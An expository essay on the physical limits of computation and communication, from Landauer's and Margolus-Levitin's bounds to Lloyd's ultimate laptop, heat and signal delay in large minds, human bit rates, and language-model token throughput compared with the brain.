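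At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-kilowatt machine can therefore erase at most

1,000 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second

According to *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020), conventional computers use around 10⁸ times the minimum energy, for the sake of reliability and speed. The B200 chip fits that figure, since it draws about a kilowatt and performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses about 150 million times the minimum for one bit. But a single multiplication passes through several hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. A chip that did the same arithmetic in the same way could therefore be at most a few hundred thousand times more energy-efficient.

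Reliability accounts for part of the gap. The barrier between 0 and 1 has to be about 41*kT* high, or 60 times Landauer's minimum, to keep heat from flipping a bit more than about once in 10¹⁸ tries. Today's chips lose that energy as heat each time they switch, though in principle a circuit could recover most of it.

### How quickly matter can change state

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system's energy limits how fast it can change. Quantum mechanics describes a system as a combination of components with different energies, each of which oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system has reached a fully distinct state when its overlap with the old one is zero. If a component with energy *Eₙ* has weight *pₙ*, the overlap after time *t* is the sum of

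*pₙ* (cos *x* − *i* sin *x*), where *x* = 2π*Eₙt*/*h*

and *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The proof uses the fact that cos *x* is never less than 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*) when *x* is zero or more. Averaged over all the components, this gives

sum of *pₙ* cos *x* ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* − (2/π) × (sum of *pₙ* sin *x*)

where *E* is the average energy above the lowest possible level. When the overlap is zero, both sums are zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, so the change takes at least *h*/4*E*.

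A bit can flip back and forth at this speed. A system that passes through a long series of different states needs a time of at least *h*/2*E* for each change, which allows about 3 × 10³³ changes a second per joule. The machine must contain this energy but need not use any of it up.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He divided the total energy of a piece of matter (its mass times the speed of light squared) by Planck's constant, which Earley gives as 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second per kilogram. Bremermann started from the uncertainty principle for energy and time, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes the validity of his treatment as largely disputed. His figure has held up better, since it is exactly half of Margolus and Levitin's rate for long sequences.

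Brains are far slower than these rates. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that biological information processing is much slower than Margolus and Levitin's bound, except in photosynthesis. Quantum computers reach the bound, but only if *E* counts just the energy of the interactions that carry out their logic. That energy is tiny, so a quantum computer can be slow even when it reaches the bound.

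Researchers also dispute whether the bound limits computing at all. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer that performs any number of logic steps while passing through only about three fully distinct states. The computer is in a superposition of many stages of the calculation at once, so its state at each moment overlaps heavily with its state the moment before. The ratio of its speed to its energy grows without limit as the calculation gets longer.

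The design does not give unlimited speed. If the forces between its parts stay at a fixed strength, the energy shrinks while the speed stays about the same. Jordan also doesn't know whether such a machine could tolerate noise. But he seems right that energy alone sets no ceiling, and he suggests adding limits on how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals travel. If there are *ρ* bits per cubic metre and signals move at speed *v*, a step that involves two neighbouring bits takes at least about

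1 / (*ρ*^(1/3) × *v*)

Atoms in a solid are around 0.2 nanometres apart, and light covers that distance in 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. If each atom stored one bit, neighbouring atoms could exchange signals about 10¹⁸ times a second, several hundred million times the clock rate of a desktop processor.

### How many bits a channel can carry

Claude Shannon found the corresponding limit for communication in 1948. A channel that uses a range of frequencies *F* hertz wide, with signal power *S* and noise power *N*, can carry at most

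*B* = *F* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits a second without errors. A radio channel one gigahertz wide, with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, can carry about 10 gigabits a second. Doubling the range of frequencies doubles the capacity if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Doubling the power adds only one more gigabit.

A sender can save energy by spreading a weak signal over a very wide range of frequencies. Heat produces noise power of *kTF*, so as the bandwidth *F* grows, the capacity approaches *S*/(*kT* ln 2). In that limit, sending a bit takes *kT* ln 2 of energy, the same as the minimum needed to erase one. At room temperature, the gigahertz channel uses about 145 times as much energy per bit.

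At very high frequencies Shannon's formula for heat noise no longer applies, because energy comes in indivisible quanta. For a single channel that carries power *P* and can use every frequency, quantum theory gives a maximum of

√(π*P*/3*ħ*) / ln 2 bits a second

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. One watt can carry 1.4 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, which is hundreds of thousands of times as much as a fast optical link in a data centre. The capacity grows only with the square root of the power. Four channels that share one watt can therefore carry twice as much as a single channel with the whole watt, and the best way to move a lot of data is through many channels side by side. How many fit depends on the area they have to cross.

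### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) combines several of these limits. It describes a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that is as fast as physics allows. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If each operation took *h*/4*E*, Margolus and Levitin's time for a single flip, the computer could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

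Lloyd calculates the machine's memory from its entropy, which measures how many different states it could be in. For a kilogram of energy in a litre, entropy is highest when the energy is approximately a gas of light at 590 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The gas could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and each could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Real laptops are slower because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it isn't used for computing, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit.

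The laptop can compute much faster than it can remove errors. It has to push each wrong bit out through its surface, and if it does this by radiating heat at the temperature of its memory, it can remove about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second. That is one for every 7.5 billion operations, so its error rate can't exceed about one in 10¹⁰. Even then, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would flow through it, roughly the output of the Sun and enough to replace all its energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would need to run below its maximum speed.

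Getting data in and out is about as restrictive. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates the maximum rate by assuming that every bit in the machine moves outwards at the speed of light. For a machine about 10 centimetres across, this gives around 10⁴¹ bits a second and a *C*/*B* of about 4 billion operations per bit. Data transfer would limit the ultimate laptop on any task that needs fewer operations per bit. By comparison, a B200 with a 400-gigabit network connection has a *C*/*B* of about 5,600.

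The ratio falls if the machine is smaller. Lloyd also considers crushing the kilogram into a black hole 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius. It would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second but hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and a signal could get round it in about the time that one bit takes to flip. Its ratio of operations to bits exchanged would be about 1/2π, the lowest that physics permits and not far from Amdahl's old rule of one to one. (It would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and its user would have to recover the answer from the radiation. Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone could do this.)

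The first limit a computer reaches depends on the work. If each step needs a signal from the far side of the litre, the ultimate laptop could take only 3 billion steps a second, because light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres. That is about the clock rate of an ordinary desktop processor, and signal delay would leave almost all of the laptop's speed unused. If the work splits into parts that hardly communicate, errors or data would limit the laptop before energy did.

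In ordinary matter, heat would be the first limit on computing speed. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of atoms, with one bit on each nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A single connection would also limit the machine, since reading out 10²³ bits at 10¹² bits a second would take thousands of years. Lloyd therefore says such a machine needs many connections in parallel.

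Gambini, Porto and Pullin put the ceiling lower than Lloyd does. In *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, they argue that gravity limits how accurately any clock can keep time, and therefore how fast a quantum computer can run. Their bounds for the ultimate laptop are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel work and a billion times tighter for serial work. For the machine made of ordinary atoms, the serial limit falls only from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹.

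### Do such distant limits matter?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh has cited the universe's fundamental limits as one reason to doubt that machine intelligence will undergo runaway growth. Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that these limits may be too far beyond practical reach to matter. This is surely right for Bremermann's limit and the ultimate laptop, but less obviously so for heat and signal delay. Conventional arithmetic is within a factor of perhaps a few hundred thousand of the heat limit, and signal delay already affects the design of every fast computer.

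Physical limits also mean that more computing power cannot always make up for a bad algorithm. Lloyd calculates that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) applies this figure to a learner that starts with no knowledge and searches through possible programs in the manner of Levin search. Even using all of those operations, the learner could be sure of finding only patterns that can be described in about 400 bits or fewer, the equivalent of 50 characters of text. Özkural takes this as a reason for learning in small steps that build on one another.

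### A faster mind must be smaller or more divided

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. It travels about 20 in optical fibre, and signals in the thin wires on a chip are slower still. If every part of a mind has to receive a signal from every other part before the next step, each step takes at least as long as a signal takes to cross the mind.

A fairly fast nerve fibre carries a signal across the human brain in about 10 milliseconds. The table shows how wide a machine could be if light had to cross it in the same fraction of the time a thought takes.

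| Speed compared with a person | Time to cross | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 milliseconds | 3,000 kilometres |
| 1,000 times | 10 microseconds | 3 kilometres |
| 1 million times | 10 nanoseconds | 3 metres |
| 1 billion times | 10 picoseconds | 3 millimetres |

Light travels about 20 million times as fast as a nerve signal, so a mind that thought at human speed could be as wide as a continent. A mind a million times faster would have to fit in a room. At 500 million times human speed, which Yudkowsky's 286 estimate implied, the hardware could be no more than six millimetres across.

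These widths assume that each thought depends on the whole machine. A larger mind can keep its speed by dividing into regions that work mostly independently and exchange results occasionally. Lloyd measures how divided a computer must be by comparing the time a signal takes to cross it with the time a bit takes to flip. For the ultimate laptop the ratio is about 10¹⁰, so each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. He recommends a compact machine for serial work, and a large one, with its energy spread out, for work that splits up easily.

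The delays become extreme in the "Jupiter brains" of Anders Sandberg's 1999 paper on the physics of very large information-processing objects. Light takes nearly half a second to cross a body as wide as Jupiter. If each region thought a million times faster than a person, it would wait the equivalent of 11 days for an answer from the far side. In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) contrast the human brain, whose parts are close together but have very little energy, with a still larger "Dyson brain" built around a star, which would have enormous energy but suffer from delays. If a Dyson brain were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a message would take about 17 minutes to cross it, equivalent to 32 years at a million times human speed.

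Such a system would resemble a civilisation more than a person. Its throughput could be immense, but any line of thought that needed the whole system would move more slowly than in a human brain. Its size would make it latency-bound even if it had no contact with the outside world.

### Do large minds run short of data?

A simple geometrical argument suggests that large minds become I/O-bound. Processors fill a volume, while the channels that connect them to the world have to cross its surface. If a sphere's radius doubles, *C* grows eightfold with the volume but *B* grows only fourfold with the surface area, so the threshold *C*/*B* doubles. A mind that keeps growing will eventually wait for data on any task whose operations per bit stay fixed.

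The argument leaves out heat, which also has to escape through the surface. A machine that erases bits gives off heat in proportion to the number of steps it takes. If there is a limit to the power each square metre can carry away, the maximum number of steps per second is also proportional to the area. Doubling the radius then multiplies both *C* and *B* by four, so their ratio doesn't change. Earley concludes that in a large machine of this kind only an outer shell can compute, although the interior can still hold memory. Fins and folds help only up to a point, because the heat still has to pass through the smallest convex surface that encloses them.

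The balance could be close to Amdahl's. Erasing a bit and sending a bit take the same minimum energy, *kT* ln 2. At the theoretical limit, a surface that carries away the heat of *n* erasures could carry roughly *n* bits of useful data instead.

Engineers can raise the heat limit considerably. One participant in a discussion of Cannell's work pointed out that the computing hardware can be small if a coolant carries the heat to a much larger radiator. Pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres would remove about 400 megawatts if water flowed through them at 100 metres a second, entering just above freezing and leaving at boiling point. A million B200s packed into a cubic metre would produce a gigawatt, so three such sets of pipes could cool them. However, the pipes also have to pass through the surface, and a cube ten times as wide would contain a thousand times as many chips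 but have room for only a hundred times as many pipes.

### Computing without erasing

A machine that didn't erase anything could escape Landauer's minimum. Some logical operations lose no information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be recovered from the output. AND loses information, because three pairs of inputs give 0. A reversible version keeps its two inputs and adds a third bit, which it flips only if both inputs are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the answer, and running the same operation again restores the original bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps can carry out any computation.

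Without friction or noise, a reversible computer would need no power. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed one that computes with billiard balls colliding on a frictionless table. Bennett calculated that even the changes in gravity caused by turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the resulting errors would require erasing bits, which dissipates energy.

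Practical proposals accept some heat and reduce it by running slowly. Suppose the circuits in each cubic metre attempt *λ* steps a second, some forwards and some backwards, and make a net progress of *r* steps a second. When *r* is much smaller than *λ*, they give off heat at a rate of about 2*kTr*²/*λ* per cubic metre. Halving the speed therefore cuts the heat to a quarter. If a machine of volume *V* and surface area *A* can shed power *φ* per square metre, then

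*V* × 2*kTr*²/*λ* ≤ *φA*

Solving for the total speed, *r* × *V*, gives a maximum of

√(*AV*) × √(*φλ*/2*kT*)

Part II of *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) gives this formula for a sphere. Earley proves that no computer at an ordinary temperature can scale better than √(*AV*), which strengthens an earlier result by Michael Frank. Only at absolute zero could computing grow in proportion to volume. The table shows how much each quantity grows as a sphere gets larger.

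| Radius | Channels through the surface | Computing that erases bits | Reversible computing | Computing if heat did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

So the geometrical argument applies only weakly to reversible minds. When the radius grows a hundredfold, *C*/*B* rises ten times instead of a hundred. The extra computing comes from using more material at a slower pace. In the sphere with a radius of 100, each cubic metre makes a tenth as much progress per second as in the smallest sphere, so a serial line of thought takes ten times as long. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones, as Lloyd mentions, but nobody runs large AI systems on them.

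### Rent's rule

Chip designers have their own version of the relation between surface and volume. Around 1960 E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, compared the number of logic gates in blocks of circuitry with the number of wires leaving each block. He found that the number of wires was roughly

*t* × *gᵖ*

where *g* is the number of gates, *t* is the number of connections that a single gate has, and *p* is usually between 0.5 and 0.8. With *t* = 4 and *p* = 0.6, a block of 1,000 gates needs about 250 wires and a block of a billion gates about a million. The number of gates per wire rises from 4 to 1,000.

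The surface of a solid block grows as its volume to the power 2/3, and the edge of a flat chip grows as its area to the power 1/2. The wires of a circuit with *p* = 0.6 would therefore outgrow the edge of a flat chip, but not the surface of a solid block. If *p* is above 2/3, even a solid block eventually has too little surface for its wires. Designers then have to send several signals in turn along the same wire, or reorganise the circuit so that its parts communicate less.

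Rent's rule describes how much communication circuits need, while the geometrical argument concerns how much the surface can supply. Rent's rule also deals mostly with traffic between parts of one machine, and complete systems usually have far fewer outside connections than it predicts. A processor with billions of gates has only several thousand contacts, because designers put functions that exchange a lot of data on the same chip. A growing mind would probably also keep such functions together. Rent's rule is therefore better evidence that large minds would have trouble with their internal wiring than that they would run out of data from the world.

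### Is the brain close to the energy limit?

Cannell argues that evolution has brought the brain close to the practical limit of energy efficiency for machines that erase bits. If he is right, hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room left to improve, whereas a brain a million times less efficient than physics allows would leave room for a millionfold improvement. He concludes that AI would then take off more slowly, and that later AI hardware would have to resemble the brain.

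His case depends heavily on the energy cost of wires. To send a bit, a circuit charges a wire to some voltage *V*, which takes an energy of

½ × capacitance × *V*²

A typical wire has a capacitance of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, however thin it is, as long as the insulation shrinks with it. The voltage can't fall much below a tenth of a volt, because random heat motion is equivalent to about a fortieth of a volt. At a tenth of a volt, moving a bit one millimetre takes 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, more than 200,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase it. At one volt, it takes a hundred times as much energy.

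By this reckoning, an efficient machine has to avoid moving data. The brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, whereas a graphics processor moves every weight across the chip. Cannell estimates that this gives the brain's layout an advantage of roughly 10,000 to one, though a graphics processor recovers much of it by using each weight many times after fetching it.

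Cannell also derived the energy needed to send a bit along a wire by treating the wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on reliably. This gave the same capacitance per metre, a match he considered far too close to be chance. A critic thought the model unphysical and doubted that the minimum loss in a wire grows with length in this way. Another pointed to Ethernet cable, which carries 10 gigabits a second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit per metre, counting both directions, or about a hundredth of what the capacitance formula gives at 2.5 volts. The cable uses less energy because each bit is a pulse only a few centimetres long, so the sender doesn't have to charge the whole cable for every bit. The formula describes the short, thin wires on today's chips quite well, but it doesn't set a physical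 limit for all wires.

Other critics questioned what Cannell was measuring. One said that he counted all the brain's activity as useful computing, when nobody knows how much of it thought requires. An algorithm that needed a tenth of the operations would use less energy than the brain even with identical wires. Cannell answered that he had compared the brain with physical limits, not with what it would take to imitate it. That defends his claim about the hardware but leaves open whether a more efficient algorithm is possible, as did his disagreement with Byrnes over memory.

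The most important reply on speed is that a machine can use more power. Birds fly further than aeroplanes on the same amount of energy, but aeroplanes are faster because they burn much more fuel. Cannell's own figures support this. He estimates that 1,000 brain-sized minds on 1,000 graphics processors would draw about a megawatt. Each mind would use a kilowatt, which would cost about $2,000 a year for power and cooling. His critic replied that at this price energy was hardly a constraint. Both agreed that a machine a billion times less efficient than the brain would be impractical, but that one a hundred or a thousand times less efficient would not be.

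Efficiency makes high speed cheaper. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If a machine were exactly as efficient and used the same energy for each operation at any speed, a mind a thousand times faster than a person would need 20 kilowatts. At Cannell's price, that is $40,000 a year, or $40 for each year's worth of human thinking. A mind a million times faster would need 20 megawatts, and if it were the size of a brain, that heat would have to leave a volume of little more than a litre. The fast-flowing water in the earlier example could carry it off through pipes with a total cross-section of five square centimetres, though moving the heat from the circuits into the water would be much harder. Light would cross the machine in half a nanosecond, well within the 10 nanoseconds allowed at that speed.

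The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that energy per operation stays constant at higher speeds. Circuits usually waste more energy when they switch faster, and neurons may be efficient partly because they are slow. If energy per operation rose in proportion to speed, as it does in a reversible machine, a mind sped up a thousandfold would need 20 megawatts, and one sped up a millionfold would need 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity uses.

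## How many bits a thinking system takes in and puts out

A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person also gets through data a thousand times faster, so it matters how much data thinking uses. For people, that depends on where it is measured. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second, while behaviour puts out about 10 bits a second.

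### What the senses take in

The larger figure comes mostly from the eye. To measure how much information a single cell transmits, experimenters give it the same stimulus many times. They treat variation between the repeats as noise and variation that follows the stimulus as signal, then use Shannon's theory to convert the two into bits. By this method, a cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, transmits about 270 bits a second. An eye has 6 million cones, so together they transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

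Much less leaves the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. A strong stimulus can make them fire 50 times a second on average, and each spike carries about 2 bits:

10⁶ fibres × 50 spikes per second × 2 bits per spike = 10⁸ bits per second

The retina has therefore compressed the picture at least tenfold before the brain receives it.

Both figures are capacities, and the useful information is probably far smaller. Adding up the cones counts each one's signal as new information, but neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light. Video is also repetitive, so it can be compressed. High-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits a second uncompressed, but services stream it at about 5 million, according to The New York Times (2024). They predict each frame from the last and drop detail that viewers don't notice. If the eye's data could be compressed as much,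 an eye would take in about 5 million bits a second.

### What people put out

For behaviour, Zheng and Meister ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, and count only the differences that matter to the task. Their main example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. If the characters were random, each would carry 5 or 6 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit, which Shannon estimated in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a text. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. (Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down a great deal when they have to copy random letters.)

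The same reasoning gives similar rates for very different activities:

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits, one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to a talk in English | 800 characters at 1 bit each | 1 minute | 13 |
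| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

People hardly move while they take in the cube or the cards, so slow fingers can't explain the low rates. Pure thought seems no faster. In Twenty Questions, a good guesser can find the right item with 20 yes-or-no answers, so the other player must have picked it from about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. That choice amounts to 20 bits and takes a few seconds, so the player thinks at 10 bits a second or less.

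Some activities have higher rates. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and 39 for speech. The speech figure comes from a comparison of 17 languages by the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who multiplied syllables per second by the information in each syllable. Languages spoken at more syllables per second had less information in each one, so the rates were fairly similar across all 17.

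Speech therefore has two figures, 13 and 39 bits per second, and most of the difference comes from how well the listener is assumed to predict what comes next. Coupé and colleagues got 39 by assuming a listener who knows only the previous syllable. The figure of 13 comes from Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, which applies to someone who has followed the whole passage and so is surprised less often. The number of bits in a message always depends on what the receiver already knows, and the same problem comes up with language models.

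### What the ten bits leave out

The most serious objection is that people do many things at once that Zheng and Meister don't count. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called their case for conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). He and Andrew Pruszynski then replied in *Nature Neuroscience* with *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

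Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts a number on the missing movement. He divides the body into 14 groups of joints, gives each group 10 possible positions and lets the positions change 10 times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

Angle's company, Paradromics, makes brain implants with many channels, so it has an interest in a high figure. The calculation is also too generous because it treats every posture as equally likely, whatever came before. An arm halfway through a throw can reach only some postures in the next tenth of a second. Zheng and Meister warn against the same mistake with the keyboard, where counting keys overestimates the information in English. On the other hand, ten positions per group is much too coarse for a violinist's fingers.

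Zheng and Meister answer the objection mainly through their definition. They ignore how hard the typist strikes each key because it makes no difference to the text and the typist probably didn't plan it. They leave out activities such as dancing, for which a rate would be hard to define. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister also argues that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, because perception runs at about the same rate as movement.

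*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) defends the definition with the example of someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The solver makes a few choices a second about which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. Gripping the cube, coordinating the muscles and making small corrections by touch are complicated, but they carry out a choice the solver has already made. Practised routines, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism handle most of these details.

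Researchers can also count precision when a task requires it. The psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954 that hitting a smaller or more distant target takes more information. In the version now commonly used, hitting a target of width *w* at distance *d* takes log₂(*d*/*w* + 1) bits, so a target 15 widths away takes 4 bits. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for people using a mouse. Zheng and Meister also analysed the twisting force that a tethered fly produces when its surroundings rotate. Their measurement included every small variation in the force, but it contained only 0.62 bits a second of information about the rotation.

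These results suggest that fine control adds less information than its complexity implies, though a mouse pointer and a tethered fly each use only a small part of what a body can do. A person walking, talking and carrying a cup of tea probably exceeds 10 bits a second. Even so, Angle's figure of 465 bits a second would reduce the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output only from a hundred million to about two million. For intellectual work, 10 bits a second is the more relevant figure, because a theorem or a plan doesn't depend on its author's posture. A robot would need the higher rate, at least between its motors and whatever controls them.

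Zheng and Meister also consider whether the brain stores far more than people can report. They find little evidence for photographic memory, since anyone who had it would win every memory contest. An artist who draws a city after a 45-minute helicopter flight would need to absorb only about 4 bits a second to get 1,000 buildings right. Raising kittens among vertical stripes rewires their visual cortex, but learning that edges lie within a 40-degree range instead of a 180-degree one takes only about 2 bits (log₂(180/40)).

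If people can learn at most 10 bits a second, a person who learned without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. That is fairly close to Byrnes's original estimate of 10 gigabytes for human knowledge, and about a ten-thousandth of what the brain's synapses could hold by Zheng and Meister's count.

### Would a faster connection to the brain help?

Elon Musk has said that people "have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and his company Neuralink makes brain implants partly to solve it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would exchange about 10 bits a second with a computer through any implant, and that he could use a telephone instead. Existing implants are slower: one decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second.

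Jiang agrees that extra electrodes give diminishing returns. An implant may record an enormous amount of neural activity, but a word that is active in the brain may be one of several the person is considering, or one they have decided not to say, so somebody still has to choose the intended word. But Jiang points out that all existing measurements come from people using natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible.

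The low rate seems to come from doing one thing at a time. The retina and the early visual cortex process every part of a scene in parallel, but people at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that this is a legacy of early animals that could swim in only one direction at once. A machine has no such ancestry, and its owner can run a hundred copies if it needs to follow a hundred conversations.

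### Converting tokens to bits

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list. Llama 3's list has 128,256 entries, so naming one of them takes

log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits

A token therefore can't carry more than 17 bits. In practice, most tokens carry much less because they are easy to guess. If a model gives a token probability *p* just before the token appears, the token carries −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1000 carries about 10.

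Developers train models to minimise the average of this number, so training reports effectively give the information content of text. The formula DeepMind fitted to its 2022 model Chinchilla implies about 2.8 bits a token. A token is about four characters of English, so Shannon's estimate gives about 4 bits a token. Three bits a token is a reasonable round figure for ordinary prose, though an unfamiliar subject, a page of telephone numbers or a weaker predictor would raise it.

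Bits do not measure how useful a text is. If a model always picks its most likely token, its weights and the question fully determine its answer. Anyone with a copy of the model and the question could compute the same answer, so it contains no new information for them, even if it is a proof that took hours to compute. An information rate leaves out that computation, which Charles Bennett's logical depth measures.

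### The state behind each token

Llama 3 70B handles far more data internally than the 17 bits in each token it puts out. Before it scores the possible next tokens, it holds a list of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much as the output token. The model's key-value cache also grows by about 2.6 million bits for every token.

The model mostly avoids Musk's problem of squeezing a rich inner state through a tiny outlet, because it can read the cache directly when processing later tokens and doesn't have to express everything it has worked out. The machine can also recompute the whole cache from the text and the weights, so the cache contains no information about the outside world that wasn't in the text. It adds to memory traffic but not to the data exchanged with the world.

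Squeezing the output into one token does limit the model in one way, because results from the last layer can reach the first layer of the next step only through that token. A model that reasoned in its internal numbers, as Branwen proposes, could pass on up to 131,072 bits per step instead of 17. That could reduce the number of steps it needs to think something through, but the amount of data it exchanges with the outside world would stay the same.

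### Text, video and network links

The table puts these rates side by side. It counts 17 bits per token, which favours the language model.

| Stream | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typist | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B writing for one user on a B200 (57 tokens a second) | 970 |
| Llama 70B writing on Cerebras hardware (1,500 tokens a second) | 25,500 |
| Dial-up internet | 50,000 |
| Llama 3 70B reading on a B200 (16,000 tokens a second) | 270,000 |
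| High-definition video | 5 million |
| Optic nerve, or home Wi-Fi | 100 million |
| Typical American home download | 262 million |
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion |
| Data-centre network link | 400 billion |

The dial-up and Wi-Fi figures are from The Transmitter, and the home download figure is from The New York Times. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives a somewhat higher video rate of 8 million bits a second for a good YouTube stream.

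A dial-up modem from the 1990s could carry all the text one of the fastest systems writes for a user. Systems read faster than they write, but nearly a thousand B200s would still be needed to read text as fast as an ordinary American home can download it.

Machines can take in text much faster than people can. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put input and output speed first in their list of digital advantages over biological intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They say that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and expect the advantage to grow with more computing. The speed they describe is plausible, since a single B200 could read a 100,000-word book (about 133,000 tokens) in about eight seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours.

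The machine's advantage is much smaller for output than for input. At 3 bits a token, the B200 reads about 48,000 bits a second, over a thousand times as many as a person, but writes only about 170 bits a second for one user, 17 times the typist's rate. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI would need suitable sensors and actuators for high-bandwidth contact with the physical world. They think such interfaces will matter greatly but do not try to forecast them.

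The advantage is clearest when machines communicate with each other. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies of an AI can share what they learn by sending each other raw adjustments to their weights. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, one full set of adjustments is about 10¹² bits. A data-centre link could carry it in three seconds, while sending it at the rate of human speech would take 900 years.

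### How many operations go into each bit

Dividing operations by bits shows whether data could limit a system's speed. For the brain, the table uses 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough. For a language model, it uses Llama 3 70B, because developers don't publish the sizes of the leading models. Llama 3 70B performs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it reads or writes.

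| System and stream | Operations | Bits | Operations per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, input from all senses | 10¹⁵ a second | 10⁹ a second | 10⁶ |
| Brain, input from both optic nerves | 10¹⁵ a second | 2 × 10⁸ a second | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Brain, output as speech | 10¹⁵ a second | 39 a second | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, output as deliberate choices | 10¹⁵ a second | 10 a second | 10¹⁴ |
| Model, text input or output, at most | 1.4 × 10¹¹ a token | 17 a token | 8 × 10⁹ |
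| Model, text input or output, ordinary prose | 1.4 × 10¹¹ a token | 3 a token | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Model, text output with 100 tokens of private reasoning behind each | 1.4 × 10¹³ a token | 17 a token | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Model, video input | 3.6 × 10¹³ a second | 5 × 10⁶ a second | 7 × 10⁶ |

The video row assumes that a model of this size takes in video as Google's Gemini 2 models did by default, at one frame a second and 258 tokens a frame. The row with private reasoning is higher because reasoning tokens go back into the model but never reach the user, so they add operations without adding traffic. All the model's figures leave out the extra arithmetic for attention, which grows with the length of the text.

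The brain's figures are less certain, because its operation count could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. They also assume that all of the brain's computation serves the stream in question, but some of those 10¹⁵ operations go to other tasks, such as keeping a person upright and monitoring background sounds.

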